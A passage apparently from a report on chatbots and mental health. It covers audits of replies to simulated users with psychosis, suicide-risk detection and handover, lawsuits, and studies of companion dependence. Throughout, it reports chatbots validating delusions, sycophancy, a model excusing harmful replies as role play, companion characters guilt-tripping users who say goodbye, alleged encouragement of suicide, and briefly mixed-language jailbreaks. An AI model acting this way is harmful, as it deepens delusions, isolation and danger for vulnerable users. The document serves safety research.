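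Simulated users with psychosis or mania received the most concerning replies. Psychologically healthy simulated users with the same aims received less concerning ones, so the risk depended on the combination of the user's problem and the chatbot's behaviour. For example, encouraging a confident plan may help someone who is depressed but make mania worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average score (1.02), followed by GPT-5 (3.02), and Grok 4 had the worst. Newer versions generally did better than older ones, except for Grok.

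One Claude model had also played the users and another had done the rating, which could have favoured Claude. With GPT-5 in both roles, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.9, which was worse than before but still the best score. Twenty-seven clinicians also rated some of the exchanges. Their ratings correlated at 0.49 with the LLM's and 0.41 with each other's. The LLM therefore did about as well as another clinician would, but clinicians disagree a lot about which replies are concerning.

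Replies became more concerning as conversations went on. This fits a loop, but the simulated users had instructions to provoke failures and may simply have pushed harder over time.

An experiment with rewritten replies is better evidence. The researchers found the first reply in a conversation that scored 7 or more on a ten-point scale, replaced it with a calmer one, and let the conversation continue. They compared this with a version that kept the original reply. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's replies scored 0.41 points lower in the rewritten version, with no clear sign that the effect was fading. One better reply can therefore improve the ones that follow, though only slightly. A developer could use a program to check each reply before the user sees it and rewrite any that start to escalate.

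### Reassurance without end

In obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), an unwanted thought causes anxiety, and the person does something to relieve it, such as washing, checking or asking for reassurance. Suppose a man drives over a bump and wonders whether he has hit a cyclist. He asks a chatbot, which explains that he would have heard an impact and seen damage. He feels better for ten minutes, then wonders whether it was a child, who would have made less noise, and asks again.

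Each answer may be accurate and kind, but together they keep the disorder going. The standard treatment, exposure and response prevention, would have him drive the route without going back to check or asking anyone about it, so that he learns he can live with the doubt. A chatbot that answers every time undoes this. His wife would notice the twelfth question in an evening and might refuse to answer, but a chatbot can produce a new explanation each time he rephrases the question. If he opens a new conversation, it may have no record that he has asked before.

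In the *Nature Medicine* audit, OCD was the least concerning of the five vulnerabilities, and requests for reassurance were the least concerning of the six aims. This is some evidence that OCD is not a special danger. But the simulated conversations lasted at most ten turns, and reassurance does harm when it is repeated over weeks. A judge who sees one calm, accurate answer has little reason to mark it down. The case against endless reassurance therefore rests mainly on what clinicians know about reassurance from people. A tool for people with OCD needs a test that counts repeated questions across days.

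### Disagreeing without starting an argument

A frank reply can also strengthen a belief. One explanation comes from motivational interviewing, a counselling method that the psychologists William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed from work with problem drinkers. Most people who need to change have reasons for and against changing. If a helper argues for change, the person tends to argue against it, and becomes more convinced by hearing their own arguments.

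The helper therefore asks questions, reflects back what the person means, and asks permission before giving information, so that the person can put their own doubts or reasons for change into words. The method was designed for habits such as drinking, not delusions. But the same caution makes sense with delusions, because someone who believes in a plot can decide that a helper who flatly denies it is part of it.

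Suppose the woman who lost her job has finally texted Amira. She tells a chatbot that Amira took two days to answer, obviously thinks she is a failure, and isn't worth texting again. The table shows a poor reply and a good one.

| Reply | Wording | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | "That must really hurt." | Acknowledges the feeling, which is a good start. |
| Poor | "Two days of silence tells you where you stand." | Treats her guess as a fact. |
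| Poor | "Stepping back from people like that takes strength." | Praises the withdrawal that keeps her lonely. |
| Poor | "I'm always here when you need to talk." | Offers the chatbot as a replacement for her friend. |
| Good | "Two days is a long wait when you were nervous about texting." | Acknowledges the feeling without agreeing about Amira. |
| Good | "I can't tell what she thinks from that. What did she write?" | Admits what the chatbot doesn't know and asks for evidence. |
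| Good | "Has she ever been slow to reply for some other reason?" | Lets her find another explanation herself. |
| Good | "Would you be willing to suggest a day for that walk and see what happens?" | Moves towards an action that tests the prediction. |

A blunt reply such as "She doesn't think that, so just text her" would fail because the chatbot can't know what Amira thinks, and the woman would probably defend her conclusion by listing other times people have let her down. If Amira's message turns out to be cruel, the chatbot should accept that and help the woman choose someone else to contact.

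The chatbot can tell the man who suspects his colleagues that it sounds frightening to feel watched at work, and that a meeting can stop for many reasons. It can ask how sure he is, what else could explain what he saw, and whether someone he trusts has noticed the same thing. It shouldn't help him collect more signs of a plot, even as a story or a game. Moore and colleagues found that one Qwen model's reasoning often justified harmful replies by treating the conversation as fiction or role play. If the user asks directly whether the chatbot believes in the plot, or whether it is conscious, it should answer plainly, because an evasive answer can allow the delusion to continue.

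The chatbot also needs a limit on repetition. It can answer a factual question once. If the user asks again without new facts, it could reply: "You've asked this three times tonight, and the doubt came back each time. I don't think another answer will help. Could you leave it for ten minutes and do what you'd planned this evening?" Ideally the user agrees to this limit beforehand, while calm, since a sudden refusal can feel like a punishment and send them to another chatbot. The limit shouldn't apply when something has changed. A man who has checked the stove five times still needs an immediate answer if he now smells gas.

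No trial has tested these exact replies, but their parts come from methods with a longer record, and the rewriting experiment suggests that even one change of direction can help. Some users will probably dislike these replies. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated the critical chatbot lower and were less willing to use it again, although it made them more willing to apologise. A team that retrains its model on such ratings will gradually remove the replies it has just added.

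## Recognising danger and handing over to a person

Sometimes a user is in too much danger for any of these techniques. If someone may be about to kill themselves, a helper has to find out, help them get through the next few hours, and bring in people who can be with them or treat them. A chatbot can ask the right questions and help write a plan, but it can't sit with anyone or take them to hospital, so it needs a reliable way to involve somebody who can.

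### What crisis workers do

A trained crisis worker asks directly, "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" A question such as "You're not going to do anything silly, are you?" makes it easier for the person to say no. Research hasn't found that asking puts the idea into people's heads. If the person says yes, the worker asks whether they have a plan and when they might act on it, then listens to their account of what has happened before suggesting anything.

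Together they write a safety plan, a short personal list to follow when suicidal thoughts get worse. *The experiences of consumers, clinicians and support persons* describes six parts that a plan usually has. The table shows how each part might be filled in if the woman who stopped seeing her friends after losing her job became suicidal.

| Part of the plan | What she might write |
|---|---|
| Warning signs | I stop answering messages and lie awake thinking I'm a burden. |
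| Things to do alone | Walk to the library. |
| Company that takes her mind off it | Coffee with Amira. I don't have to explain. |
| People to ask for help | My sister, at any hour. |
| Professional help | My doctor and the crisis line. |
| Safer surroundings | My sister looks after anything I might use to hurt myself. |

In six studies with 3,536 participants, people who made this kind of plan had a 43% lower risk of suicidal behaviour than people in control groups (95% interval 20 to 59%). The studies found no clear effect on suicidal thoughts, so a plan may help people get through such thoughts without making them less common. In *Safety planning-type interventions for suicide prevention*, House (2022) replied that the reviewers were "too sanguine" in treating these findings as proof that the plans work.

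The results for young people are worse. Albaum, Irwin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Planning Interventions for Suicide Prevention in Children and Adolescents*, found five studies of safety planning on its own, which together showed no reduction in suicidal thoughts, attempts or return visits to hospital. *Suicide prevention in primary health care among socially vulnerable populations* reports stronger results for programmes that combine safety planning with follow-up calls or help with referrals. A chatbot that writes a good plan and does nothing more would therefore be offering the version with weaker evidence.

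Crisis lines are harder to test, because researchers can't ethically leave a random half of suicidal callers unanswered. Callers often feel less distressed by the end of a call, but without a control group nobody can tell how much of that relief would have come without the call.

### How poorly anyone can predict suicide

Algorithms do not predict suicide attempts accurately enough to decide who should get help. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies of algorithms for predicting suicide or self-harm leading to hospital treatment, usually from health records. Only 6 to 17% of the people the algorithms labelled high risk went on to harm themselves or die by suicide. The algorithms also missed 18 to 55% of those who did. They were no better than older risk questionnaires, which many clinical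 guidelines already advise against using.

Much of the difficulty comes from how rare suicide is. Suppose an algorithm is ten times as likely to flag someone who later harms themselves as someone who doesn't. The table shows how its accuracy depends on the group it is used on.

| People and outcome | Share with the outcome within a year | Share of flagged people with the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| General population, suicide | 0.01% | 0.1% |
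| People leaving hospital after self-harm, suicide | 2% | 17% |
| People leaving hospital after self-harm, further self-harm | 16% | 66% |

In the general population, 999 of every 1,000 warnings would be false. Spittal and colleagues conclude that hospitals shouldn't ration help by predicted risk. They recommend that everyone treated for self-harm get an assessment of their needs, treatment for the risks that doctors can reduce, and aftercare.

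A chatbot has a somewhat easier job, because it only has to notice what someone is telling it now, not forecast the next year.

### How many users show signs of danger

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania and that 0.15% may be unusually attached to the chatbot. These groups overlap.

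The Australian Psychological Society calculated at the time that, with 800 million weekly users, these tiny percentages came to about 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning and 560,000 with signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods improved. They date from October 2025 and cover one company's users, so they are a rough guide for other services. A purpose-built mental health chatbot probably has a much higher share of users at risk.

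### What false alarms mean for the response

Suppose a detector catches 90% of users who are at risk (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 99% of those who aren't (its specificity). This sounds excellent. But if 0.15% of users are at risk, then among 100,000 users:

correct alerts = 150 × 0.90 = 135

false alerts = 99,850 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

share of alerts that are correct = 135 / (135 + 1,000) ≈ 12%

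The detector also misses 15 people. For half of its alerts to be correct, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% of safe users to about 0.14%. Judging single messages is harder. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and at that rate only about 4% of the same detector's alerts would be correct.

Whether 12% is good enough depends on what the tool does next. Showing a helpline number to 1,000 people who don't need it does little harm, so a tool can do this on weak evidence. But someone who gets the same helpline message every time they mention feeling hopeless may learn to stop mentioning it.

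Changing the conversation has slightly greater drawbacks but achieves more, because the chatbot can ask the direct question that a crisis worker would ask. The answer works as a second test. In an invented example, 80% of the people at risk answer yes, and so do 2% of the others. That leaves 108 correct alerts and 20 false ones, so 84% are correct. But 27 people at risk have answered no, and the chatbot shouldn't treat that answer as proof that they are safe. It can still offer them the helpline and ask again if they write something else worrying.

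Alerting a person takes more labour than any other response. At 800 million users, the original detector would raise about 9 million alerts a week. If each took five minutes to review, the company would need around 19,000 full-time reviewers, compared with about 2,100 if the chatbot asked the question first. If the company sent police or called a relative on the first alert alone, it would be wrong almost nine times in ten, and an unexpected police visit can be frightening or dangerous. A company should reserve these steps for people who have said they may act soon, or whose messages are hard to interpret any other way.

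### Tests with suicidal users

OpenAI tested its October 2025 version of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. By the company's own standards, 91% of the replies were acceptable, up from 77% for the version released in August. For psychosis, mania and similar problems, the figure rose from 27% to 92%. Clinicians who compared replies about suicide found 52% fewer undesirable ones from the October version than from the older GPT-4o.

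These results suggest a real improvement, but OpenAI wrote the test, defined a good reply and built the automatic grader. Even its clinicians agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time. The company chose hard cases for the test, so the remaining 9% isn't the failure rate in everyday use. Still, if just 1% of the 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal planning each week got an inadequate reply, that would be 12,000 people a week.

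Explicit statements such as "I'm going to kill myself" are easy to recognise, but "I just want everything to stop" may come from someone who is suicidal or someone fed up with noisy neighbours. Leading models missed subtle signs like this in Mpathic's test. A keyword detector does badly here because it can flag a joke about suicide but miss a goodbye message that contains none of its keywords.

Mixing languages can also weaken safeguards. Suhas and colleagues describe a study in which attempts to get round chatbots' safety rules succeeded 9% of the time in English and 69% when the prompts mixed languages. Those were deliberate attacks, but many people mix two languages when they write to their families, so developers should test whether the safeguards work for them too.

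Tests of long conversations have produced mixed results. OpenAI reports that its models stayed over 95% reliable in a set of long conversations chosen as likely to go wrong. But in DelusionEval, the newer GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm less often when given a longer history. Suhas and colleagues cite a medical safety test of 27 models in which the median score fell from 9.5 to 5.0 over several turns with a hostile user. The tests define failure differently, so their results may not contradict each other. A developer would be unwise to rely on the most favourable one.

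Developers can check their own tools with an open test called VERA-MH. Clinicians who rated its conversations agreed fairly well with each other (0.77), and an LLM judge's ratings agreed about as well with the clinicians' consensus (0.81).

### What companies have changed

In September 2025 OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to its slower reasoning models, which it said follow safety guidelines more consistently. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that the company also planned stronger protections for teenagers, easier access to emergency services, and a way for users to name trusted contacts. By late October it had expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks during long sessions.

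OpenAI has since added parental controls, which can notify a parent who has linked their account to a teenager's. It has also added software that estimates whether a user is under 18. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with them.

Each of these can fail. A teenager can open a second account that no parent has linked. Age estimation will sometimes misclassify a 15-year-old as an adult. A parent may be the person the teenager is afraid of, so automatically notifying parents can make things worse for some of the young people who most need help. Letting users choose their own trusted contact avoids that problem if they do so before a crisis.

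### Lawsuits over deaths

Frances and Pierre (2026) counted at least ten lawsuits filed by the end of 2025 against OpenAI and Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI. Seven of the ten people the lawsuits concerned had died by suicide. A year later, there were 33 coordinated cases against OpenAI in California alone, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

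The table lists the main groups of cases. Information on the Character.AI settlement comes from OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* (2026), on the state cases from Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), and on the two Google cases from AI Law Wiki and Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*.

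| Cases | Main allegation | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia and four related suits against Character.AI and Google | Chatbots harmed minors, some of whom died by suicide | The parties settled in principle in January 2026, on confidential terms and without admitting liability. Other suits continue. |
| 33 suits against OpenAI in California | ChatGPT encouraged suicide or delusions | Before one San Francisco judge in December 2026 |
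| Florida and eight other states against OpenAI | The company misled the public about safety | Florida sued in June 2026, the others in October |
| Seven Tumbler Ridge suits against OpenAI | The company didn't report a future school shooter | The families sued in federal court in April 2026 |
| Gavalas v. Google | Gemini manipulated a man into suicide | As of April 2026, a first case conference was due in June |
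| North Carolina parents against Google | Gemini on a school laptop coached a 13-year-old's suicide plan | The case moved to federal court in November 2026 |

The best-known of the California cases concerns Adam Raine, who died at 16. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they allege that the company could block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm in the same way. According to AEI, an American think tank, OpenAI responds that ChatGPT repeatedly refused his questions about self-harm and directed him to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times.

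Both accounts could be true. Even if OpenAI's count is right, it doesn't show that any of those messages led him to speak to someone. A crisis worker wouldn't hang up, and a chatbot that had ended the conversation, as some plaintiffs say it should, might have left him alone with the same thoughts.

In another case, the parents of Zane Shamblin, who was 23, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to withdraw from other people and that he came to depend on it. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), they also claim that he died after a four-hour conversation in which the chatbot romanticised suicide. If they are right, isolation led to more time with the chatbot and then to more isolation, which is the kind of feedback loop a helper should break.

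The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, didn't alert emergency services when he wrote about suicide, and later helped him plan posts to appear after his death. If this is accurate, the danger was explicit, and detecting it wouldn't have required interpreting subtle signs.

Some cases involve harm to others. Fortune (2025) reports that the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman whose son killed her and then himself, alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his paranoid beliefs about her. Michigan Public (2026) reports that in the Tumbler Ridge cases, families of people killed or injured at a Canadian school say OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning". The families' law firm, Edelson (2026), says this happened in June 2025, eight months before the attack.

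The Tumbler Ridge claim is about what a company owes other people once its own system has flagged a user. Planned shootings are far rarer than suicidal thoughts, so reporting every flag would send the police the names of many innocent people. But a company that has reviewed an account and found a specific plan has much more evidence than a flag alone, and the rarity of shootings is then a poor excuse for staying silent.

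Much of the California litigation depends on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, a company can be responsible for a dangerous defect even if it took reasonable care. OpenAI argues that it provides a service, which would put it outside those rules. The families reply that making the chatbot emotionally intimate was a design defect. In the Garcia case, the court treated Character.AI's chatbot as a product, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), but the case later settled.

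The complaints give one side's account and usually quote selected messages. Like the reported cases of psychosis, they can't be used to estimate how often chatbots cause harm, but they identify failures a developer should test for, including a chatbot that detects danger, shows a helpline, and then continues the conversation as before.

### What a working handover needs

If software only shows a phone number, a person who may barely be able to get out of bed still has to arrange the help alone. A handover is complete only when someone else knows what is happening and has agreed to take over.

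Suppose the woman who lost her job writes that everyone would be better off without her. The table shows how a chatbot could bring in her sister.

| Message to her | What it is for |
|---|---|
| "When you write that, are you thinking about killing yourself?" | Replaces a guess with an answer. |
| "I'm glad you told me. Do you think you might act on it tonight?" | Shows how quickly somebody has to reach her. |
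| "I'm a program and can't come to you. Who could be with you this evening?" | Finds a particular person who is available. |
| "Shall we write to your sister together? You decide what she needs to know." | Gets her consent and passes on the context. |
| "Has she answered?" | Checks that contact was made. |
| "Then let's try the crisis line now. Keep this open while it rings." | Provides another route when the sister doesn't reply. |

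The person or service has to be reachable when the user needs help and from the user's country. In the United States people can call or text 988, but that number would have been no use to a boy in Lebanon. Developers should check their lists of helplines regularly, since a number that no longer works may be the only one someone tries.

Consent is easiest to get in advance, so the tool can ask people at sign-up whom to contact and what it may tell that person. For a user's sister, a message such as "She's having thoughts of suicide, is at home alone and has agreed that you can call" is more useful than a copy of the conversation, which might contain things the user would never want her family to read. The message also spares the user from explaining everything again. If the contact is a clinician, the tool should send the safety plan too.

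If she says she is about to act and refuses to contact anyone, her safety comes before her consent. A trained member of staff should then decide whether to call emergency services. The company needs to have told her beforehand that it may do this, even though the warning will make some users disclose less. It also needs a way to find out where she is, which a chatbot usually doesn't have.

Few tools in the research literature have even a written protocol for acute risk. In a scoping review by Gaus and colleagues (2025), cited by Suhas and colleagues, only 18% of 114 studies had one. On average, the studies met 1.3 of 12 criteria for responsible use, and a third met none. Some studies may have had unreported safeguards, but anyone choosing a tool should ask to see its protocol.

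Trials can rely on research staff to step in, as the Therabot trial did, but the developer of a public product has to pay for that cover every night of the year. Before release, the developer can have a tester pose as a suicidal user at three in the morning on a public holiday and time how long a person takes to answer. After release, the developer should count how many users reached someone, since the number of helpline messages shown is a poor measure of that.

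## Ending the help without leaving the person dependent

Most help should end when the person can manage without the helper, and therapists plan for this from the start. Chatbot support usually has no last session, and the companies that provide it may earn more when people keep coming back. In a month-long experiment, chatbots that acted like friends made users more attached to them but did not improve the users' mental health.

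### How therapy plans its end

In CBT, therapist and client usually agree on a rough number of sessions at the beginning. Towards the end they meet every two weeks and then perhaps once a month, so the client has longer to deal with problems alone. The therapist also does less in each session. If the woman who stopped seeing her friends after losing her job is dreading a party, the therapist asks how she would plan for it and helps only if she gets stuck.

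In the last sessions she writes a plan for setbacks. It might list an early sign (leaving messages unanswered for two days), what to do first (text Amira and walk to the library, whatever her mood), and when to ask for help again (two bad weeks despite doing both). She writes it expecting bad weeks, so that she doesn't take the first one as proof that therapy failed.

Much of the benefit of therapy comes early. In 1986 the psychologist Kenneth Howard and his colleagues pooled data on more than 2,400 patients and estimated that about half had measurably improved by the eighth session and three quarters by the twenty-sixth. This is a good reason to review progress within the first two months, but not to stop everyone after eight sessions. People who improve quickly often leave early, and those who stay may need longer.

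The gains from CBT also tend to outlast the treatment. In 2005 Steven Hollon, another American psychologist, and his colleagues reported on 104 people whose depression had improved with either cognitive therapy or medication. Those who had finished therapy could have up to three booster sessions over the next year, and 31% of them relapsed, compared with 47% of people who stayed on medication and 76% of people who switched to a placebo. The difference between finished therapy and continued medication could be due to chance. A 2013 meta-analysis by Cuijpers's team similarly found that people who had CBT did clearly better than people who had stopped medication, and possibly better than people who kept taking it. Withdrawal symptoms can look like a relapse, so stopping an antidepressant is best planned with a doctor.

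The toy model from earlier shows why lasting gains matter when judging a chatbot. With s = 2 and g = 0.8, distress settles at 10. Suppose one tool teaches a skill that lowers g to 0.6, and another only soothes the user every evening, taking 1 point off each day's distress:

skill: 2 / (1 − 0.6) = 5

soothing: (2 − 1) / (1 − 0.8) = 5

The two tools look equally good while people use them. If both disappear, the person who learned the skill stays at 5, and the other person is back at about 9 within a week. A developer who measures distress only in active users can't tell which tool they have built.

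### Products that earn from continued use

Therapists can also earn from sessions a client no longer needs. But the ethics code for American psychologists requires them to end therapy when a client no longer needs it or benefits from it, and many therapists have a waiting list from which to fill the place. A chatbot company that charges a flat monthly fee earns nothing extra from one more message, but it loses money when someone cancels. An app that shows adverts can earn from every extra minute of use.

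Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, interviewed 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. Eight of them also kept a diary for four weeks. Most had started with tasks such as work or school assignments and gradually moved on to personal matters. Several complained that conversations had no natural end, because the chatbot kept asking questions even after they told it to stop. Sessions in the diaries lasted from 15 minutes to four hours, and one man who cut down after long daily use said he felt withdrawal. The researchers contrast this with therapy, where the gaps between sessions give people time to practise. They argue that accountability should shift from individual replies and crisis responses to the design and business incentives behind such use.

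The participants often knew the risks and carried on because they had no good alternative. One had given up therapy because of the cost, and another didn't want to wear out her friends by complaining. The study covered 18 people who were already regular users, so it can't show how common these problems are. It also can't show that anyone designed the closing questions to keep people talking, since the model may have picked them up in training.

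The evidence on companion apps is stronger. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had an LLM chat briefly with characters in five popular apps and then say goodbye. The characters responded to 374 of 1,000 goodbyes by trying to make the user stay, for example by sounding hurt, hinting at a secret or describing themselves grabbing the user's arm. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. A sixth app, the wellbeing-focused Flourish, did this in none of 200 goodbyes.

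The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 American adults, who talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then had to say goodbye. After an ordinary farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average. When the chatbot replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds. Curiosity helped explain the longer stays, and anger helped explain why people sent more messages after the pushier replies. Enjoyment explained neither. Among people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. An extra minute is harmless in itself, but a product that resists a goodbye is training people to rely on it more. These tactics may also hurt the business, because in a further experiment they made people more inclined to quit the app.

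### What weeks of chatbot use do to people

Heavy chatbot users are often lonelier than light users, but this may be because lonely people use chatbots more. Randomised trials can test whether chatbot use makes people lonelier.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so this is a correlation.

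The differences between the randomised groups were tiny. People who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than people who could choose any topic. These comparisons don't rest on randomisation alone, because the researchers adjusted for time spent, which the assignment itself had changed (6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice, 4.4 with text). Loneliness and contact with other people both fell a little across the whole study. Without a group that used no chatbot, nobody can say whether ChatGPT or the time of year was responsible.

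In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) changed the chatbot's personality instead. They adjusted the internal activity of an LLM to make five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, claimed to have feelings and acted as if it cared about the user. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version, and the participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares the versions that sought a relationship with those that avoided one.

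| Outcome | Effect of seeking a relationship |
|---|---|
| How engaging people found it (0 to 100) | +7.4 |
| How helpful people found it (0 to 100) | +0.2 (could be chance) |
| Sadness when conversations ended (0 to 100) | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future (0 to 100) | +5.8 |
| Emotional health (standard deviations) | 0.00 |
| Social health (standard deviations) | +0.04 (could be chance) |

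The appeal of the friendly versions also faded. Their lead in engagement ratings fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth, while people's sadness at parting grew. Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking something from wanting it, and 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person showed this pattern. The pattern isn't a diagnosis of addiction, and much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose access. But the experiment does show that developers can design a chatbot to cause attachment, and that its users get no more help from it.

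Sycophantic chatbots may affect how people see their friends. The main experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 Americans in four groups for three weeks. Three groups had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and the fourth had no chatbot. At the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one (d = 0.20). People with the sycophantic chatbot were also nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family, though they didn't spend less time with other people.

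That difference is small, and because the comparison is with a neutral chatbot, it doesn't show that sycophantic AI is worse than no AI. The researchers also chose dilemmas where agreement could do harm, such as whether to end a friendship. They attribute the difference to the chatbot making it feel easy to be understood. In a separate experiment, people who had just talked to a sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend or relative understand the same problem.

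Surveys cover longer periods but can't establish causes. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were more involved with their chatbots at the second survey spent less time with people and had lower wellbeing. The researchers think chatbots displaced human company, but they measured chatbot use and human company in the same survey, so losing touch with friends could equally have come first.

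Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. Increases in chatbot use predicted more loneliness when loneliness was measured with a single question. On a broader measure, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use didn't predict feeling more disconnected. Folk told 404 Media that the results suggest a loop in which loneliness and chatbot use feed each other, but cautioned against calling it a spiral because other changes in people's lives could explain both.

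### When the alternative is nobody

These experiments mostly used general samples, and many participants had friends to talk to. Someone who is housebound or new to a country may have no one to talk to except a chatbot. For them, one could be better than nothing and might help them practise talking to people.

There is good evidence that AI companions relieve loneliness in the short term. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. The effect also appeared in a week-long study.

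Feeling better straight after a conversation may not make someone less lonely later. In UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), 296 new university students spent two weeks texting another student, chatting with a supportive bot or writing one sentence a day in a journal. The bot improved its users' mood, but only the students who texted a person became less lonely. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared the companion app Replika with word games. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the trial randomly assigned 183 people to use one or the other daily for three weeks, and the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships compared with the games. The games were more habit-forming than the chatbot, which is a reason not to assume that every companion app is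 addictive.

Most of the evidence that chatbots lead people to other people comes from users' own accounts. Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, surveyed 1,006 students who had used Replika for over a month, 90% of whom were lonely. About 23% said that it had encouraged contact with people and 8% said that it had replaced some of that contact, while the rest didn't say. Thirty students volunteered that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. Nobody can check what would have happened without it, and students who found the app useless had probably stopped using it before the survey. Even so, taking such a tool away from someone without replacing it would be reckless.

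The argument is most plausible for older people who live alone. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* (Satake, Costello and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of chatbots, smart speakers and robots, over half of which recruited older people living alone. Loneliness fell by 0.35 standard deviations, but this is a before-and-after change with no control group. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled three randomised trials with 190 people, and the result was too uncertain to show benefit or harm. Few of these systems used LLMs. Isolation may also make people more vulnerable, since Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower wellbeing among people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI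 companions. This is another correlation, and it could arise because unhappier people seek more support.

A chatbot is probably worth offering to someone with nobody to talk to, because it brings relief that evening. We don't know whether it makes them less lonely a month later.

### Signs of dependence

Fang and colleagues measured emotional dependence (feeling that one needs the chatbot and being upset without it) and problematic use (compulsive use that damages the rest of life). The table adds the pattern of wanting without liking, and two signs based on the goals of therapy.

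| Sign | What a user might notice | What a developer can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting without liking | "I open it more, but it helps less." | Whether use rises while ratings fall |
| Distress at separation | "I panicked when the app was down." | Answers to a weekly question about being without it |
| Damage to daily life | "I was up until three talking to it again." | Sessions that run past a bedtime the user has set |
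| Fewer people | "I haven't told my sister anything for weeks." | Time with others, from a weekly question |
| No independent skill | "I can't answer a text without asking it first." | How many planned tasks people do without its help |

Hours of use alone are a poor sign of dependence. Someone may talk to a chatbot every night for two weeks after a funeral and then stop. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024) found no direct link between session length and loneliness, but problematic use was one of the factors that connected them. A better test is a planned week without the chatbot, with a check on distress at the end. This test is not suitable for anyone who is in danger or has no other support.

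### Sending people back to their own lives

A support tool can copy the way therapy ends. It can offer a six-week course, then a weekly check-in, then a monthly one, and give users a written plan they can use without the app. As the weeks pass, it can ask "What does your plan suggest?" before offering advice. Once the woman has decided to invite Amira for a walk on Thursday, it can say "Good luck on Thursday" and ask nothing more.

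Goodbyes should be short and kind. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, 16% of people who said goodbye to the coldest version of the chatbot felt worse afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5% for the other versions. Developers have little reason to simulate friendship, since the friendlier versions were no more helpful. Letting users choose the chatbot's style won't solve the problem, because 55% of people who tried all three of Ibrahim's chatbots wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Their main reason was that they felt it understood them.

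Reminders to see friends may not be enough. In the study by Fang and colleagues, the text version of ChatGPT mentioned the value of human connection in 23% of its messages, more often than the voice versions did, but its users were no less lonely. Helping someone write to a particular friend, then asking the next week whether they met, is more likely to work, though these trials didn't test it.

Companies also end relationships without warning. One man in the study by Vecchione and colleagues had spent months building a romantic companion and was distressed when OpenAI withdrew the model behind it. A company that plans to change or retire a model should give notice and let people keep their plans and notes.

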